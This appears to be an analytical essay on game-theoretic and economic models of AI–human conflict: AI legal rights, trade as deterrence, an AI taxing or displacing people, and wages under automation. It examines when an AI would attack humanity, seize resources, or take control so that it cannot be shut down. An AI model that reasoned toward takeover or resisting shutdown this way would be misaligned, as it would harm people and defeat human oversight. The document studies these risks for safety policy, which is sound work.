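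Even then, peace is not the only stable outcome. If one side expects the other to attack, it should still attack first. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. The trust needed for peace depends on the total value of trade. If trade is worth 5,001 to each side, a player should trade only if it is at least 99.9 percent sure the other will too. At 6,000 it needs to be 50 percent sure, and at 30,000 less than 4 percent. Peace can therefore survive a lot of suspicion when the trading relationship is long and valuable, but not when it is only slightly better than war.

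Salib and Goldstein would build this trust by granting the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous. People could take everything a weak AI produces, so paying it would be a costly and therefore believable sign that they mean to cooperate. But AI companies would bear most of the cost, because they would have to give up part of what their systems earn, while everyone would benefit from a lower risk of war. Companies are unlikely to do this voluntarily, and Salib and Goldstein accept that the law would have to require it.

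### How long trade has to last

The figure of 1,667 rounds assumes that a gain in the distant future is worth as much as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein note that they leave out discounting of later gains, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. That is true only if the player is very patient. If each round's gain is worth *δ* times the one before, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *δ*, the discount factor, is above 0.9994. For a less patient player, no number of rounds is enough. At a discount factor of 0.999, for example, endless trade is worth only 3,000.

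The risk that trade will end has the same effect. If trade has a fixed chance of ending in each round, a perfectly patient player can expect to earn 3 divided by that chance, which is more than 5,000 only if the chance is below 0.0006, or one in 1,667. For an AI with a discount factor of 0.9998 that sees a 0.0005 chance of trade ending, either factor alone would leave trade worth more than 5,000, but together they reduce its value to about 4,290, so the AI would attack.

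How strict these conditions are depends on how long a round lasts, which Salib and Goldstein do not specify. If a round is a day, a chance of 0.0006 per round comes to about 20 percent a year, and the risk of trade ending could easily be lower than that. If a round is a year, trade would have to last more than 1,667 years on average. In practice, the conditions depend on how many years of trade would match what the AI could seize at once.

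An AI's trade with humans could end if a new government cancelled its rights, a company replaced it with a better AI, or people attacked. The AI has to consider all these risks, so it could have reason to attack even friendly trading partners if their laws changed often.

### When both sides know that trade will end

The condition becomes much harder to meet if both sides know which round will be the last. Suppose an attacker keeps what it has already earned. In the last round, a deal is worth 3, a surprise attack is worth 5,000, and there is no later trade to lose, so both sides attack. In the round before, both expect this. Waiting would bring 3 from one more deal and then 1,000 from the final fight, while a surprise attack would bring 5,000 immediately, so both attack a round earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both sides attack in the first round without ever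 trading.

Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that cooperation emerges only if the game has no fixed number of rounds, but their appendix contains a three-round example in which both sides trade to the end. Each deal is worth 4, so three bring 12, while a lone attack is worth 10. Both sides keep trading because Salib and Goldstein treat the 10 as the attacker's total for the whole game, so a player who attacks in the last round loses everything it earned before. Letting the attacker keep most of its earnings is more realistic, because an AI that had already used them for research or to pursue its goals could not lose them by going to war.

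The two sides do not need to know exactly when trade will end. If both are certain that it will be over by some round at the latest, they will attack in that round if they reach it. Expecting this, they will attack in the round before, and so on back to the first round. A shared certainty that AI will have no use for people by 2100 would be enough, in principle, to make them attack at the start.

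In practice, cooperation is unlikely to collapse this early. Each side would have to be sure of the end date, sure that the other was sure, and so on through thousands of steps. Few decision-makers would start a war based on such a long chain of reasoning. But the chain gets shorter as the end approaches, so the danger is greatest in the last years of trade. Copeland's theory of trade expectations similarly implies that states may attack while trade is still high because they expect to lose it.

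### What the AI could earn alone

Salib and Goldstein treat trade as producing gains indefinitely and victory as producing a one-time gain. But an AI that had defeated humanity could keep producing things for itself. The following calculation, which is not from their article, adds this possibility.

Suppose that after a successful attack the AI gets the 5,000 and also earns *s* in every round by working alone. With a discount factor of 0.9999, endless trade is worth 30,000 to it, and attacking is worth 5,000 + 10,000*s*. Trade is better only while *s* is below 2.5, compared with the 3 it gets from trading. In general, the AI prefers trade only if *s* is less than 3 − 5,000(1 − *δ*):

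| Discount factor | Most the AI can earn alone before it prefers to attack |
|---|---|
| 0.9994 | 0 |
| 0.9995 | 0.5 |
| 0.9999 | 2.5 |
| 0.99999 | 2.95 |

A more patient AI has more reason to keep the peace, but only while people add enough to its income. With a discount factor of 0.9999, an AI that could earn 2.6 alone would attack even though dealing with people would earn it 0.4 more a round. Peace can therefore fail well before people stop adding to the AI's income.

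One could object that the 5,000 already includes everything the AI would produce after its victory. If so, that figure would have to rise as the AI became more productive, and 1,667 rounds would no longer be enough to match it.

The damage a war would do to the AI matters too. If a war would leave it 5,000 worse off, perhaps because people had wrecked its chip factories, it would keep the peace until *s* reached 3.5. With that much to lose, it would tolerate people even if they slightly reduced its income.

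### The limits Salib and Goldstein accept

Trade in resources could keep the peace only until those resources had passed to whoever valued them most. After that, contract rights would make people safer only if human labour were worth something to AI. Salib and Goldstein think it could stay valuable for a long time because of comparative advantage. Even if people did a job less well than an AI, they might give up less by doing it.

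They accept that the argument fails if the AI is short of something that people need to stay alive. An AI limited mainly by energy would do better to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". The argument also fails for an AI that could beat humanity with almost no loss to itself, or that was not short of anything.

Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI would have to be very powerful to ignore the costs of war and gain nothing from trade. To ignore the costs of war, it would need to be almost certain of winning, with cheap weapons that killed people but left the world's resources intact. It would also have to win so quickly that people facing defeat could not destroy the things it wanted. To gain nothing from trade, it would need practically unlimited time, computing power and energy, because otherwise hiring a person would free some of these for more valuable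 work. People could also deliberately raise the cost of war. Salib and Goldstein suggest a standby system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt an AI much more than it would hurt people.

An AI would attack as soon as its reasons for peace were together worth less than what it could seize, even if it still faced some risk in a war and still gained a little from human workers. The reply is right that these reasons would take a long time to disappear completely, but an AI might attack before then.

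Rights could also make an AI more dangerous, since it could spend its earnings on weapons, political influence or improving itself. Salib and Goldstein think this risk matters only for AIs of middling power. Weaker systems, including, in their view, those of early 2026, would remain under human control with or without rights. If an AI is strong enough to overpower humanity at will, they write, "we are dead either way". For an AI of middling power, war is the default outcome in their first game, so at worst rights would postpone it.

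Postponing a war harms people if they could have won it earlier but cannot win it later. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. An AI could not invest in weapons or political influence, or improve its own abilities without human oversight. The penalty for a violation would depend on how much closer it had brought the AI to being uncontrollable, even if it had done no damage yet. They would also deny AI systems any right to copy themselves, and any broad right to privacy, which could hide growing abilities. These duties make sense, but they work only while courts can punish the AI. The claim that rights can at worst delay a war also depends on the first game. If people could have kept control of an AI without fighting it, giving it money and legal protection would create an avoidable risk.

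### Power shifts and poor information

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) is more pessimistic than the joint article. It applies Fearon's bargaining model to people and AI, and argues that the usual obstacles to peaceful deals would be especially strong between them.

People and AI systems may disagree about who would win a war between them. Test scores are a poor guide to how an AI would fare, and no such war has ever been fought. Biological weapons might not affect software. Many people may also assume that AI can never be more than an obedient tool, and so be certain that humans would win.

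Such uncertainty is dangerous if both sides are too optimistic about winning, but it does not lead to war by itself, because both could be equally unsure. If a war would destroy 20 of 100 units, no division satisfies both sides once their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125 percent. For example, if each side puts its chances at 70 percent, each expects 56 units from war, and 100 units are not enough to give both that much. If each also earned 10 units from trade that war would end, a deal would be possible until the estimates added up to more than 150 percent. Trade can therefore make up for moderate overconfidence, but it would not be enough if people were certain of victory and the AI thought its own chances were better than even.

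Goldstein's other main concern is that AI may gain power quickly. AI systems improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they could improve faster still if they designed their successors. People who expected to be weaker later would have a reason to attack now, as El Mesa did in the Medellín example. Neither side could safely offer the compromise the other most wanted, because it would shift the balance of power. An AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and so would people who let an AI improve itself.

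In the joint article, Salib and Goldstein claim that contract rights avoid this trap because both sides gain from trade. Their game cannot test this, because its payoffs are the same in every round and neither side grows stronger. Trade would make people more willing to wait, but they would still have to weigh its gains against the worse terms they could expect from a stronger AI.

Goldstein thinks a war between AI and humans would be hard to limit once it started. Human armies sometimes spare cities because they have cities of their own to protect, whereas an AI might have no cities, civilians or territory. Its data centres might also be inside human cities. Goldstein proposes contract and property rights for AI systems because they would increase trade. Other proposed remedies include better ways of measuring what AI can do, limits on how fast it improves, and a territory for AI systems,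 perhaps in Antarctica.

### When an AI gains from confrontation

The risk of being shut down can give an AI a stronger motive to attack than anything it hopes to seize. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models this risk without including trade. The AI earns 1 unit in each period, and in each period there is a chance *p* that people will shut it down for good. It can take control at any time, which loses it a one-off amount *C* and that period's earnings but makes it safe from shutdown afterwards. With a discount factor of *δ*, waiting is worth 1/(1 − *δ*(1 − *p*)), and taking control is worth *δ*/(1 − *δ*) − *C*.

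With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown, waiting is worth 50.25 periods of earnings and taking control is worth 99 − *C*, so the AI attacks if *C* is less than 48.75. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 percent chance of shutdown, the limit is only 3.74. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 would not attack even if it faced a 50 percent chance of shutdown and would lose only that period's earnings by taking control. Saklakov adds that if the AI would lose nothing by attacking, people who understood this would shut it down first, so no stable peace would be possible.

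Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If instead it succeeded only half the time and failure left the AI with nothing, an attempt would be worth 49.5 − *C* in the first example. That is less than 50.25, so the AI would wait even if *C* were zero.

Saklakov also assumes that the AI earns as much after defeating people as it did before, which means it gains nothing from them. If it earned only half as much without people, it would again wait, because victory would be worth 49.5 at most. If the chance of shutdown fell from 1 percent to 0.1 percent a period, waiting would be worth about 91, and the AI would keep the peace even if losing people cut its income by only a little more than 8 percent. Rights that made shutdown less likely would therefore greatly reduce the trade needed to keep the peace, as long as the AI believed that people would respect those rights.

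## A superintelligence that taxes people

Salib and Goldstein rely on a court that can punish an AI for breaking a contract, and they concede that rights would not help against an AI able to overpower humanity at will. Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, is more hopeful about that case. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), he argues that an AI far more capable than any human, with no concern for human welfare and no government able to punish it, might still do better by taking a share of what people produce than by taking everything.

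### The settled ruler

The idea comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who asked in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) why people in 1920s China preferred a warlord who taxed them every year to bandits who robbed them and left. The warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed heavily, but his army also defeated a large band of roving bandits led by a man known as White Wolf.

A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, because the next bandit would take it. People who expect to lose everything produce very little. A bandit who settles down can earn more by taking a regular share, because his subjects keep the rest and so go on working and saving. He also gains by protecting them from other thieves and by paying for roads or irrigation that raise the income he can tax. Olson calls this stake in the whole society's output an "encompassing interest". A ruler who collects a third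 of all income will keep spending on such projects until another dollar of spending would add less than three dollars to that income.

This restraint depends on the ruler expecting to stay in power. A ruler who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's tax on it. If he has no stake in the future, he behaves like a roving bandit.

An armed group in eastern Congo did much the same. The FDLR, which grew out of the forces behind the 1994 Rwandan genocide, taxed a group of remote villages, ran courts there and rarely attacked them. Each year it collected about $500 per village in poll tax and about $83 from pillage. In 2009, 30,000 Congolese and UN soldiers drove it into a nearby forest, from which it could still raid the villages but no longer tax them. Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Ends of the State* that pillaging of these villages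 then rose by 350 percent from a baseline of 9 percent, while the FDLR's attacks on other villages did not change. Only 18 villages in the data had been under FDLR rule, but the comparison isolates the effect of the ruler's time horizon well, because the group had weak ties to the population before and after.

*On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2020) found that Congolese armed groups settled at coltan mines when the price of coltan rose. Coltan ore is bulky, so miners cannot hide it from a tax collector. Having a settled ruler from a militia or the Congolese army made people better off.

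The economist Tyler Cowen objects, in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), that Olson treats rulers as if they were maximising profit, which does not describe Stalin or Mao. Both ruled for decades, and their policies caused famines that killed millions of the people they taxed. An AI might fit Olson's assumption better, since Thompson expects it to seek the most efficient means to its goal, whatever the goal is. But such an AI would also lack the motives, such as pity or pride, that sometimes make human rulers kinder than their interests require.

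### When people can punish or leave

Thompson's AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. In the mildest of his four situations, a government can still punish it. The AI gains more by stealing zinc than by buying it if the theft goes unpunished, and less if people punish it. People punish a theft only if they would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. If they would lose 10 units by tolerating a theft and 4 by punishing it, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc. If they would lose 15 by punishing it, the AI steals. Small thefts may therefore go unpunished, much as societies tolerate some crime because perfect policing would cost too much.

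Thompson next supposes that no government can punish the AI, but that several equally strong AIs control different areas and people can move between them. The local AI can seize all the zinc, which brings it *S* once. People then move part of their production to a rival that takes less, and the local AI gets only *s* in each later year. Or it can take a moderate share, worth *T* every year, and people stay. Stealing once pays best and ordinary trade worst, with *T* and *s* in between, so the AI never trades. It takes the moderate share if

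*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

where *δ* is its yearly discount factor. The right side is the extra it would get by stealing everything today. The left side is the discounted drop in what theft yields, from *S* the first time to *s* in each later year.

People's freedom to leave protects them only while another AI wants them. If rival AIs no longer needed human producers, they would compete for land and energy instead, and people cannot take those with them when they move. An AI that left half its territory to people might then fall behind a rival that removed people from its own.

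### A ruler without rivals

The third situation is closest to Olson's. A single AI rules everyone, and nobody can leave. The AI can still lose future income by stealing everything, because people who have lost all their zinc have little reason to produce more. Thompson's condition for restraint is the same as before, but *T* is now a tax.

A simple example, which is not Thompson's, shows how such a ruler would choose its tax rate. Suppose people would produce 100 units a year without taxes, and each percentage point of tax lowers output by 1 unit:

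| Tax rate | People produce | Ruler collects | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ruler does best by taking half of what people produce. If it broke its word one year and seized everything, it would get all 50 units people had produced expecting to keep half, instead of its usual 25. If it could get only 5 units a year from them afterwards, it would lose 20 in every later year, so it would keep taxing if its discount factor was above 0.56. Thompson thinks an AI would easily be that patient, because a digital system with backup copies has no natural lifespan.

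He also thinks such an AI might limit its own power, for example by fixing its tax rate, so that people would produce more. Olson doubts that an absolute ruler can do this, because no judge can hold the ruler to a promise.

### Payment in advance

Thompson's last situation is meant to be the bleakest. The AI has only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc, so it has no future income to protect. People can respond by producing only what they need to live on, which makes stealing from them worth less to the AI than ignoring them. But the AI can still pay them in advance for zinc that they will mine later, and if they failed to deliver, it would take the little they had. The AI pays if *β* ≥ *I*/*E*, where *E* is what the zinc is worth to it after paying, *I* is what it could earn by ignoring people, and *β* is its discount factor for the wait.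 If *E* is 30 and *I* is 20, *β* has to be at least two-thirds.

Thompson says people's welfare gets worse from each situation to the next, but his payoffs do not support this. People get the full gains from trade both when they can punish the AI and when it pays them in advance, while the AI that taxes them pays them nothing.

This model has a historical precedent. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson, 2007) describes armed caravans that travelled through west central Africa in the late nineteenth century, buying ivory, rubber and beeswax. Villagers kept few goods in stock and left the rubber and wax uncollected until a trader had paid, and traders sometimes waited years for delivery. Travellers rarely mentioned such credit earlier in the century, when caravans mostly wanted slaves. Slave raiders could seize people at once, without waiting for villagers to collect anything, and an AI could take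 land, mines and power stations in the same way. Leeson adds that a caravan with no competitors could have pushed villagers close to subsistence.

### When the land is worth more without people

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions: people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. His model gives this result because it assumes that the AI always earns less after stealing everything than it would by taxing. That is reasonable if the AI can only take more from the same people afterwards, but it could also put its own machines on their land and use their energy.

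In the tax example, the ruler collects 25 units a year. Suppose it could seize everything and then earn some amount each year from the same land and energy. The table shows how patient it would have to be to go on taxing:

| Yearly income after seizing everything | Lowest discount factor at which it keeps taxing |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 15 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 24 | 0.96 |
| 25 or more | None |

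Once the land and energy would bring in 25 units without people, the ruler will replace them, however patient it is. People still produce 50 units at that point, but the ruler ignores the half they keep because it gives no weight to their welfare. The machines that replace them therefore need to be only half as productive.

Beyond that point, patience makes the AI more dangerous. Suppose it could earn 26 units a year without people, one more than it collects in taxes, but would have to fight to remove them. With a discount factor of 0.99, an extra unit every year is worth about 100 units, so the AI would accept losses of up to four years' tax revenue in the fight. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would accept losses of only about 10 units. Some researchers hope to make AI safer by giving it short-term preferences, so that it has less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns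 that this could backfire by turning a ruler into a bandit. His warning holds for an AI that still lives off human output, but not for one that would earn more without people.

A fixed tax could delay the change. If the ruler demanded 80 units a year, people would keep everything they produced beyond that and go on producing 100. The ruler would then have no reason to replace them until the land could yield 80 without them. But people would live on 20 units instead of 25, and would have to trust the ruler not to raise the tax.

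Thompson says in a footnote that an AI able to make goods itself might still leave zinc mining to people, because its computing power would be better spent on problems only it could solve. This is the argument from comparative advantage, which doesn't account for the land and energy that people use while they work. In his conclusion, he expects a self-sufficient AI to have little reason to steal, though it might do great harm as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could then bribe it to stop, if the terms were easy to define and enforce.

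Neither answer is convincing. An AI that needs no human labour may still want the places where people live, as the settlers who displaced the fur traders did. People could bribe it only with something it wanted and could not simply take, and they would have little of that left.

A superintelligence might not spare people even if it were so rich that doing so would take almost none of its resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would kill everyone, estimates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that an AI using all the Sun's energy would give up about 5 parts in 10 billion of it by leaving Earth its sunlight. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77, which Arnault would refuse. Arnault would also refuse to buy a biscuit for $77, since he could get one for less elsewhere. An AI that cared about people even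 slightly might well give up that much energy, but Thompson's AI does not care about them at all.

### Living under such a ruler

People's lives could be bad even while the AI gained from keeping them alive. In the tax example, they keep 25 of the 100 units they could have produced, and half of the potential output is never made. Olson shows that a democratic majority would choose a lower tax rate, because it also earns wages and shares in the loss when output falls. The AI would earn no wages. It would pay for medicine and schools only as far as they raised its revenue. It would therefore have little reason to support people too old or ill to work, unless neglecting them made others work less.

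Thompson considers whether the AI might enslave people. He argues that it would provide food, health care and education if these increased what it could extract over the long run, and that its self-interest would prevent pointless cruelty. But self-interest protects workers only if losing them is expensive. Caribbean sugar planters also wanted lasting profits, and in most colonies they worked enslaved people so hard that deaths exceeded births, because they could buy replacements from Africa.

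Human dictators also die, and Olson notes that succession crises are among the main reasons their regimes fall. An AI with no natural lifespan would not face these crises. The patience that Thompson expects to keep taxes moderate could also make the AI's rule permanent.

People could be comfortable under a superintelligence without being safe. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which two AI systems win a world war with human allies and keep the survivors entertained to avoid further conflict. Once the economy can run without people, the systems use people as fuel and building material. Rulers with oil revenue have also spent freely on citizens whose work they hardly needed, but those rulers still feared unrest.

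Olson observed that hunter-gatherer tribes had little reason to keep slaves, because a captive produced too little beyond his own food to make guarding him worthwhile. An AI would face the same calculation with everyone it ruled, and the land and energy that people used would be part of their upkeep.

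## Human labour and comparative advantage

If an AI weighed people's upkeep against what they produced, the result would depend on what human work was still worth. Even if an AI did every job better than any person, it could gain by paying people to do some of them. This follows from comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain why a country that makes everything more cheaply than its neighbour still benefits from trading with it. But comparative advantage does not guarantee that people could live on the pay, or that an AI would rather hire them than take what they own.

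### Why the better worker still hires

Salib and Goldstein illustrate comparative advantage with a lawyer, Alice, and a tax accountant, Betty. Alice bills her clients $1,000 an hour and can prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty needs an hour and charges $300. Doing the return herself would cost Alice $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty and saves $200. Betty is slower, but she has the comparative advantage because she gives up less by doing the work.

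The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, applied this reasoning to an AI that beats people at everything. AI needs computing power, which is limited at any given moment, while human brains use none of it. In one example, an AI using a certain amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, and a human doctor produces $200. With the AI as engineer and the human as doctor, the total is $2,200. If the AI saw the patient instead, the total would be $1,000 plus whatever the human could earn elsewhere, which is less than $200.

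Many technologists replied that computing power would become too cheap for anyone to bother with human workers. Smith answers that a richer society would find more valuable uses for AI, so using it for routine jobs would still mean giving those up. Chip prices lend his argument some support. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted in June 2026 that the H100, an Nvidia AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, because better models had made each chip more useful.

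However, AI needs less and less computing power for a given task. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that takes $200 of computing today would take about $15 next year and just over $1 the year after, and no employer would pay a person much more than that to do it. Computing power will always have other uses, as Smith argues, but human pay also depends on how much of that power a worker saves.

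When Smith republished the essay in 2026, he stressed that it describes a possibility, which depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people. A shortage of chips is such a limit, but a shortage of energy is not, because people need energy too. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after cars arrived, but they took up city land and human care that had become more valuable for other uses, and their numbers collapsed. Smith would therefore limit the land and energy that data centres can use. His proposal assumes that people own the AI and that governments can restrain the owners.

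### An AI that is short of chips

Salib and Goldstein extend the argument to an AI with goals of its own. They imagine one that wants to find as many prime numbers as it can. It could use robots to maintain its servers, but controlling them would take computing power away from the search. It does better to have people do the maintenance in exchange for, perhaps, a vaccine formula. An AI can run many copies of itself, so time does not limit it as it limits Alice, but each copy needs chips and electricity.

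Suppose an hour of one chip's time is worth 100 units to the AI. A repair would take the AI one chip-hour, while a person would do it for goods worth 10 units. The AI therefore gains 90 units by hiring the person. This remains true no matter how clever the AI becomes, as long as the repair still takes it one chip-hour.

Now suppose that the AI has idle chips but too little power to run them, and that the energy used for the person's upkeep could have powered two chip-hours. Employing the person then costs 210, including the 10 in goods, and saves 100. Hiring is worthwhile only if that energy could have powered less than nine-tenths of a chip-hour.

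That limit could be easy to exceed. A human body runs on about 100 watts, much less than an AI chip. But the world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person, and solar panels on that much land would produce roughly 20 kilowatts on average, enough for about ten of today's leading AI chips and their cooling. An AI would have little reason to use farmland while it could still build on deserts, so this comparison matters more as available land runs short.

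Hiring people may also use computing power. Patel suggests that future AI systems will work thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people cannot follow, which would make it hard for them to work with humans. In the repair example, the AI would do better to make the repair itself if instructing the worker and checking the result took more than nine-tenths of a chip-hour.

### What a worker's hour would be worth

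In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) worked out what would happen to wages if AI could do all valuable work and computing power kept growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which people value but growth does not require. Bottleneck work might include science, national security, and food and energy production. Supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

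Restrepo concludes that AI will eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, even though comparative advantage might suggest leaving some essential jobs entirely to people. The number of people would stay roughly fixed while computing power multiplied, so the jobs left to people would hold back everything else. At some point, using chips for those jobs too would benefit the economy most. People could still do them alongside AI, and they might keep some supplementary work entirely to themselves.

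A worker then earns what it would cost to do the same work with computing power. If replacing an hour of someone's work would take five chip-hours, and each chip-hour adds $4 to output, the wage is $20. For supplementary work that AI leaves to people, the wage is lower, because at a higher wage it would make sense to automate the work. More chips raise total output but do not raise the wage. The table uses invented numbers for an economy in which human work is worth 100 units:

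| Output from chips | Output from people, all paid as wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 100 | 1% |

This could take a long time. On the lowest estimate Restrepo cites, the world's eight billion brains perform about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second, 80,000 times the computing capacity of the world's AI chips in early 2023. If computing capacity reached 10<sup>28</sup> operations a second, people would account for less than 1 percent of the total. Restrepo thinks computing capacity could eventually go far beyond that.

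Labour's share of income can fall to almost nothing without anyone's wages falling. Restrepo shows that if human skill and computing power were the only scarce resources, total wages would be at least as high as before AI, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, and competitive markets would not leave them earning less than that. In an extension where AI also does scientific research, better technology makes every hour of work more productive, so wages can keep rising while labour's share still tends to zero.

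Some workers could still lose a great deal. People with rare skills earn extra pay while AI cannot do their work, and they would lose it once AI could. Wages would adjust gradually if computing power were the main obstacle to automation, but if the obstacle were a missing algorithm, a breakthrough could suddenly cut some people's wages.

The zone without AI, which is the workers' outside option, needs land and energy. If these are scarce, the zone has to compete with the AI economy for them, and Restrepo accepts that his result about wages no longer holds. He replies that combined income from wages and land would still rise, and that people own the land. This helps landowners more than tenants, and it helps nobody if an AI can take the land.

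### Could wages fall below the cost of living?

Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that scarce land and energy could push wages below what a person needs to survive. His argument rests on diminishing returns. If labour and equipment both double while land stays fixed, output less than doubles, and each worker adds less than before. If landowners receive a tenth of all income, doubling labour and equipment lowers wages by about 7 percent, and increasing both a thousandfold halves wages, unless technology improves. AI could cause such an increase because each AI system that can replace a worker adds to the supply of labour.

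Before the Industrial Revolution, wages rarely fell below subsistence for long, because people died or had fewer children and labour became scarce again. Barnett points out that this floor would disappear if AI could do all the work, because the supply of labour would no longer depend on people surviving. The new floor would be the cost of running an AI, which could be much lower. He expects technological progress to keep wages up for many years, but thinks it must eventually slow, because productivity growth of even 1 percent a year would multiply output by about 10<sup>129</sup> over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses there is a one-in-three chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100.

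Comparative advantage is consistent with this. In the repair example, the AI would never pay a person more than 100 for a job it could do itself for 100. If the energy needed to support that person cost 200, the person could not live on the wage, even though both sides would still gain from the trade.

The economist Philip Trammell agrees in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025) that wages would fall if machines were perfect substitutes for people and natural resources were scarce enough. He thinks natural resources matter little for now, since they receive a small share of income. But he argues that wages could fall even without that scarcity, because a person's wage depends partly on the tools that others provide. If machines working alone became much more productive, investors might stop buying tools for people, and wages could approach zero. A review by Trammell and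 Korinek similarly concludes that full automation would lower labour's share of income but could either raise or lower wages.

Low wages need not mean poverty. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much better off even as wages collapse, because they would also earn income from investments. The essay appeared on the website of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, but its reasoning is sound for people who have investments and can keep them.

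### From a possible trade to a lasting peace

Comparative advantage compares trading with having no dealings at all. An AI strong enough to fight could also take what people have. The table returns to the repair example and compares what the AI gains by hiring a person for one repair with what it gains by taking the energy that the person uses, before counting the cost of a fight:

| Situation | Gain from hiring | Gain from taking the energy |
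|---|---|---|
| AI is short of chips and has plenty of energy | 90 | 0 |
| AI has idle chips and too little energy | 90 | 200 |
| Same, but a chip-hour is worth ten times as much | 990 | 2,000 |
| Same as the second row, but AI needs a tenth of the computing power for repairs | 0 | 200 |

In the second row, hiring still gains 90 because the person uses the energy whether or not the AI hires them. In the earlier case, hiring lost money because the AI had to give up that energy to keep the person alive. Peace is more profitable for the AI in the second row only if fighting would cost it more than 110 per repair. Patience would make the AI more willing to accept that cost, as it would a ruler that could earn more without its subjects.

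The last row is the most worrying because, as AI gets better at a job, it gains less by hiring people to do it, while the energy they use remains just as valuable. Improvements that make a chip-hour more valuable, as in the third row, raise both gains together, so they don't make peace more attractive.

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. In his example, the country of Freedonia can make hot dogs and buns faster than the country of Sylvania, but trade still saves Freedonia one hour of work in 26 and Sylvania five in 50. This calculation assumes that Sylvania's workers will go on existing. It leaves out the possibility that Freedonia could do better by taking Sylvania's land, and losing a saving of one hour in 26 would not be much of a deterrent.

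Higher wages for people would also leave AIs with less to gain from trade, and so with a weaker reason for peace. If one AI hired people who had no other employer, it could keep nearly all of the gain of 90. If many AIs competed for the same workers, pay would rise towards 100 and each AI's gain would shrink towards nothing. An equal split would raise the worker's pay to 55 and leave the AI with a gain of 45.

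In Restrepo's model, the extreme case, workers earn everything they add to output, so the owners of the chips receive 900 in the second row of his example whether people work or not. People can therefore have jobs, even well-paid ones, while the owners gain nothing from employing them. A self-directed AI in the owners' position would have no gains from trade to lose by attacking.

### Work that people want from people

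Some jobs might survive because customers want a person to do them. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, calls these jobs the relational sector, which includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and art. He argues that people spend more on such work as they get richer, so cheap machine-made goods would leave them with more money to spend on it. He estimates that these sectors already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States.

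Imas and Graelin Mandel tested part of this idea by asking people to bid for art prints. Bidders valued a human-made print 44 percent more when it was the only copy than when there were many. For AI-generated prints, the difference was 21 percent. This suggests that people see human work as more exclusive, though the results may not apply to nursing or teaching.

Trammell doubts that this taste will keep labour's share of income high. In a comment on the essay, he notes that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages but still spend almost nothing on human performers, because inventors have kept giving them new things to buy. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he adds that human services also take up customers' time. Someone who could have a far better experience with a machine might not attend a concert even if it were free.

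People's taste for work done by humans gives a human owner of AI some reason to value other people, but an AI with its own goals might not share that taste. Imas told Patel he had "absolutely no prior" that an autonomous AI would prefer to deal with humans. Salib and Goldstein speculate that AI trained on human writing might acquire the preference, but they don't rely on this. If an AI lacked the preference, people could keep working for one another as long as it left them the means, but it would lose nothing it valued if they stopped.

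### Jobs in 2026

The job market had not collapsed by mid-2026. In the June interview with Patel, Imas said that the share of Americans of prime working age with jobs was the highest on record apart from 2000, and that there was no real evidence of a "white-collar bloodbath". He considered reports that computer science graduates were struggling to find work anecdotal, and there were signs of rising demand for software engineers. Imas also warned that economists lack good data on which jobs are appearing and disappearing. Workers can also lose out when employment stays high. American telephone operators mostly found other work after automation between 1920 and 1940, but for lower pay.

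These figures describe an economy in which AI still depends on human work, so they cannot show what would happen if it no longer did. Even the computer industry depends heavily on people. Trammell told Patel that capital receives about half of the value of American computer and electronic products across the whole supply chain, and that this share has been very stable. Most of the rest goes to the people who make the parts, the part-making machines, and the factories' other supplies.

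## Human maintenance and self-sufficient AI

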